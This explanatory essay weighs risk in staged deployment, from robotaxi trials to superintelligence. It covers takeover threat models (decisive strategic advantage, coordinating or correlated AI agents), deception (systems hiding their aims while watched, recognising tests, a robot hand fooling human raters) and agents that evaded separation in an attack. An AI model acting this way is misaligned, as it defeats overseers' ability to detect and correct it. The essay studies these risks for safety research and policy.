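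A crash by a fairly safe car might also cause such a public backlash that the whole industry stopped, which Kalra thought could lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

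The argument applies to failures of limited size. A fatal crash is irreversible for the people in it, but regulators can still take the cars off the road and engineers can still improve them. The model does not cover a failure that would end all chance of correction.

### People who did not choose the risk

The RAND figures add up lives saved and lost across the whole country, regardless of who bears the risk. Some of that risk falls on pedestrians and road workers, who, unlike a robotaxi's passengers, have not chosen to take it. *20 Recommendations*, a set of proposals on automated vehicles, takes the strict position that experiments with new technology should not endanger road users' lives, and calls for new test facilities and stepwise testing.

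Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, compare these road tests with medical research. Drug researchers must protect their subjects, even in an emergency, but companies that test robots and AI in public do not follow the same principles. Millar and Heppner propose that these companies report harmful events so that the public can examine them, obtain informed consent, and have rules for ending an experiment. They do not ask for clinical trials of every robot or heavy testing before every release.

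Consent is the hardest of the three to put into practice, because a company cannot ask everyone who might cross the street. Human drivers also expose pedestrians to a risk of death without asking them. If a self-driving car is clearly safer than the driver it replaces, most pedestrians are better off with it, even if nobody asked them.

This reply is weaker when the car's safety is unknown, as it must be at the start of any trial. It also fails for people whose risk rises while the average falls. A fleet could prevent many crashes between cars and still be more dangerous than human drivers to people working in closed freeway lanes. Combined figures for all road users would not reveal this, so a company that wants to rely on the overall benefit also needs to count failures separately for the groups most exposed to them. Reporting and stopping rules do not depend on anyone's consent, and a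 city could require both before the first car arrives.

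## What if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct it?

A city can halt a robotaxi trial after a bad crash because its officials are still in charge and the cars still respond to them. Some researchers fear that a future AI system could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct the failure, either because everyone is dead or because the system has taken power that people cannot win back. They usually mean a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything.

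### Does every safeguard fail eventually?

The bluntest version of this fear comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue in three steps. (The second name is a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.)

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. A single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.
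3. So the safeguards on such a system have to work every time, and anything short of 100% is not enough.

Yampolskiy thinks nobody can meet this standard. In ordinary cybersecurity, a breach usually means losing money or privacy, and the defenders get another chance. He expects no second chance with a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy supports the first step with historical examples. People have picked locks, escaped from maximum-security prisons, counterfeited money and hijacked aircraft, and he knows of no security measure that has never failed. But these examples only show that kinds of security measure have failed, while the argument needs a claim about every individual measure. Most locks probably end up as scrap without ever being picked. If a system has not failed so far, his answer is to wait longer, and no observation could refute that.

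He also proposes a general rule that an AI system designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. The same paper mentions that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. Barring hardware faults, a program that plays perfectly never loses, so the rule has at least one exception.

As with the learner that risks irreversible errors, whether failure must come "eventually" depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure certain in the long run. If the risk falls fast enough for the yearly risks to have a finite sum, failure is not certain, and the chance of ever failing is at most that sum. The table compares three cases that start with a 1% risk in the first year.

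| Yearly risk | Failure within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 7% | Certain |

In the last case, the risk is 0.5% in the second year, 0.33% in the third and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the system is certain to fail eventually, but it would take almost 10<sup>30</sup> years for the chance of failure to reach 50%, while the Sun has only about five billion years left. For the first 1,000 years, this system is safer than the one in the row above, which will probably never fail. Whether a system will eventually fail is therefore a poor guide to how much danger people face in the next century.

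However, the mathematics does not determine whether the yearly risk will fall or rise. For it to fall, safeguards would have to improve faster than AI systems become more capable and more numerous. Yampolskiy compares AI safety to cryptography, where defenders face an opponent who searches for weaknesses. If a superintelligence searched for weaknesses in its safeguards, they would not fail at random, and the risk could rise every year.

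The third step treats any risk above zero as unacceptable, but people accept some risk from other dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but believes that the right choices can make them very small (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has set a tougher standard, though it still allows some risk. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the levels that people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. If people accepted a one-in-100-million risk of extinction each year, the total risk over 1,000 years would be about one in 100,000.

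### The first critical try

The second step, that one failure could be final, has had the most influence on AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 essay that developers have to solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend) on the "first critical try". In his view, that try comes when a system is first capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Scientists normally solve hard problems after several failed attempts, but he argued that they would not survive the first failure here.

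Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the time before an AI system could overpower humanity from the time after. Researchers can experiment only in the first period, but their solution has to work in the second. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Mars missions have often failed, even though their engineers understood the physics of spaceflight much better than anyone understands what happens inside a large neural network.

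The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* and found that it mixes several claims. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because if the water is poisoned, the drinker may not live to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely, so the lack of a second chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. The first try isn't special either, because people have to avoid a fatal failure on every later try too. If ten successive generations of AI systems each carried an independent 5% risk of such a failure, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%.

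In Carlsmith's analysis, a try is critical when AI systems have gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of critical try.

| Kind of advantage | What AI agents could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
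| Coordination | Several agents could take over by working together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents could disempower people by each seeking power at about the same time, without a common plan | Very hard, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

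Carlsmith thinks people could prevent the first kind and should try to. But they may need AI agents for that, for example to defend computer networks against an AI hacker. If many agents hold each other in check, they may have a decisive advantage as a group. He lists some ways to reduce this dependence on AI agents, including ordinary software that people can verify and technologies that favour defenders over attackers. But he expects that some group of agents will eventually have a decisive advantage if development doesn't slow down.

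Keeping agents from coordinating is also difficult in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Correlated choices can make a takeover by AI agents far more likely, even if the agents don't communicate. Suppose a takeover requires ten agents to seek power in the same month, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do it is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If all ten are copies of one model and always react in the same way, the chance is one in 100. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of one agent seeking power could also give many different agents a reason to act at once.

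Carlsmith also points out, more hopefully, that people can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, such as when an AI system is caught trying to take over. He adds that people sometimes succeed at something complicated the first time, as with the Moon landing. NASA had prepared for it with unmanned flights, a flight around the Moon and a rehearsal that took the landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. It had also learned from a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. These flights and tests were enough like the landing that NASA's engineers could learn most of what they needed from them.

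Unlike the Moon, though, an AI system might behave differently in rehearsals than in the real attempt. Carlsmith regards this as the core of the worry. The disputed premise is that people cannot learn enough about powerful systems from weaker ones, or from lower-stakes situations.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

In his 2022 post "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails", John Wentworth argued that humanity will probably be fine if people can see problems and fix them as they go. He concluded that most of the danger lies in situations where this process fails, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those. It could fail because a system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to react, because it hides its aims, or because its developers don't notice that something is wrong.

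Developers can even cause the last problem by rewarding what looks good. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of which video clips looked more successful. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made distances easier to judge. If people had been unable to judge the task, such as checking the design of a more advanced AI system, the researchers might never have found out.

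A system that has a goal its developers do not share also has a reason to behave well while they can still change it. Developers could then conclude from its good record only that it could not yet get away with behaving badly. Theory does not solve this problem, because theorists too have seen only weaker systems, and the kind of mentor described earlier cannot show a superintelligence what to do in situations that no person understands. Every plan for aligning a superintelligence therefore requires developers to act without knowing whether it will work, and they can at best reduce that uncertainty.

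Researchers who expect gradual progress think the steps between models are already small. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he considered current methods sufficient, argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. According to Transformer, he thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because a new model requires a lot of capital and improves fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. While the stakes are low, researchers also deliberately create misaligned models on a small scale to find out which remedies work.

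The claim about smooth progress has weakened since then. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki showed that the company's models had improved at predicting text much faster during the year. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it switched to a better model, which began to produce one groundbreaking solution after another. A steady improvement in prediction can thus produce a sudden jump in what a system can do. Mathematical ability is not a decisive advantage, but the jump shows that developers may not see a new ability coming.

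The measurements give some support to both sides. Larger models had lower (better) scores on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese news site IT之家. But the models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. These findings are evidence that lessons carry over from tests to ordinary work for models that people can still control. They do not show that lessons carry over to models that could escape control, which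 nobody can yet test directly.

Even some optimists agree on this point. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that basic methods of using AI to supervise AI worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to break once models are far beyond human level. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve.

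### Changing estimates of the danger

Expert opinion has moved in both directions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI discussed earlier, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, which is still at least a one-in-20 chance. His new estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer reports that current models have turned out more aligned than he expected.

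Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but he has become more worried. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit and warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor, adding that most people could die.

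Dalrymple estimated the chance of extinction, while Christiano spoke about a loss of control, which some people might survive. Dalrymple also gave his figure six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, had concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Nobody can check Dalrymple's figures or Christiano's warning against a record of past cases, so they are informed judgements, not failure rates. They show that well-informed people can disagree widely, even with similar evidence, about whether people will be able to correct the first serious failure.

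### Could safety measures make things worse?

If failure is certain and becomes more harmful as AI becomes more powerful, there may be a case for letting it happen early. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, and a fall that would have broken a few bones might then kill her, so the kindest thing is to refuse.

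Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to occur. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

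Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, not as settled advice, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain. But making disasters rarer is not enough, because it also postpones them until AI is more powerful. Suppose that a system without a safety measure would fail early and kill 10,000 people, while the same system with the measure could fail only later, killing ten million. The measure saves lives on average only if the chance of the later failure is below one in 1,000. The philosophers doubt that safety can keep up with the growing danger. All safeguards depend at some point on fallible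 people and devices, and preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes be ahead.

Others reply that people can limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net under the climber would. The philosophers object that such measures depend on the same fallible people and can make the time of failure less predictable. Less predictable timing raises the expected damage if harm grows at an increasing rate until the failure. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average, though the average date is the same. The philosophers concede that some measures work both ways, as handles on the rock face would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall.

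A third group accepts that safety measures make the first failure worse but thinks we should count the total harm instead. People may learn from the first failure, or AI may do enough good before it to justify the risk. The philosophers answer that if their reasoning holds for the first failure, it holds for every later one too. This assumes that what people learn from one failure doesn't let them avoid the next. Aviation is a counterexample, since airlines have learned from crashes and near misses for decades while both aircraft and safety improved.

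Their first premise is also as uncertain as Yampolskiy's. If the worst possible failure is the death of everyone, then once AI is powerful enough to cause that, further delay no longer makes the failure worse, and it gives people more years of life. The philosophers acknowledge this limit, although they think an AI system might do something even worse than kill everyone.

The plan to let AI fail early also has a practical weakness, because a system that hides its aims until it can win would produce no small early failure, even if its developers left out safeguards. People would lose the protection of those safeguards without getting a warning.

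The third premise leaves out an important kind of safety measure, which is a limit on the power of AI systems. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a rule against climbing above four feet keeps her low. A limit on AI systems' power, if it held, would make the first failure less harmful, even if failure were certain. The philosophers themselves mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

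### Limiting each step in capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They called for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before crossing each one, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would rather never build a superintelligence than build one in a way that surrendered human control. They also argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of control if it was too far beyond human understanding.

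This is a form of staged deployment in which each stage is a more capable system instead of a larger group of users. It requires a way to measure the size of a step. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve major mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

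He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He admits that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. He also says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Companies can therefore use a limit on loss to keep a step small by that measure and still not know whether it is the critical one.

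In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and can make a model much more capable. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability.

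| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies facing such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of a model's ability once all its training is complete, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

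Companies could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test text, and it would seem to be the weakest model. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

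They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them to take larger steps. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capability could jump, which is what the limit was supposed to prevent. They still support the proposal because it would allow more time and because companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too.

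Altman and Brockman did not specify who would verify compliance, nor did Pachocki. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman's essay also does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants the law to settle such matters. He proposed that public agencies or licensed testers be able to block a model's training or release, and that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

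OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As OpenAI says, without a shared standard, a company that slows down cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same.
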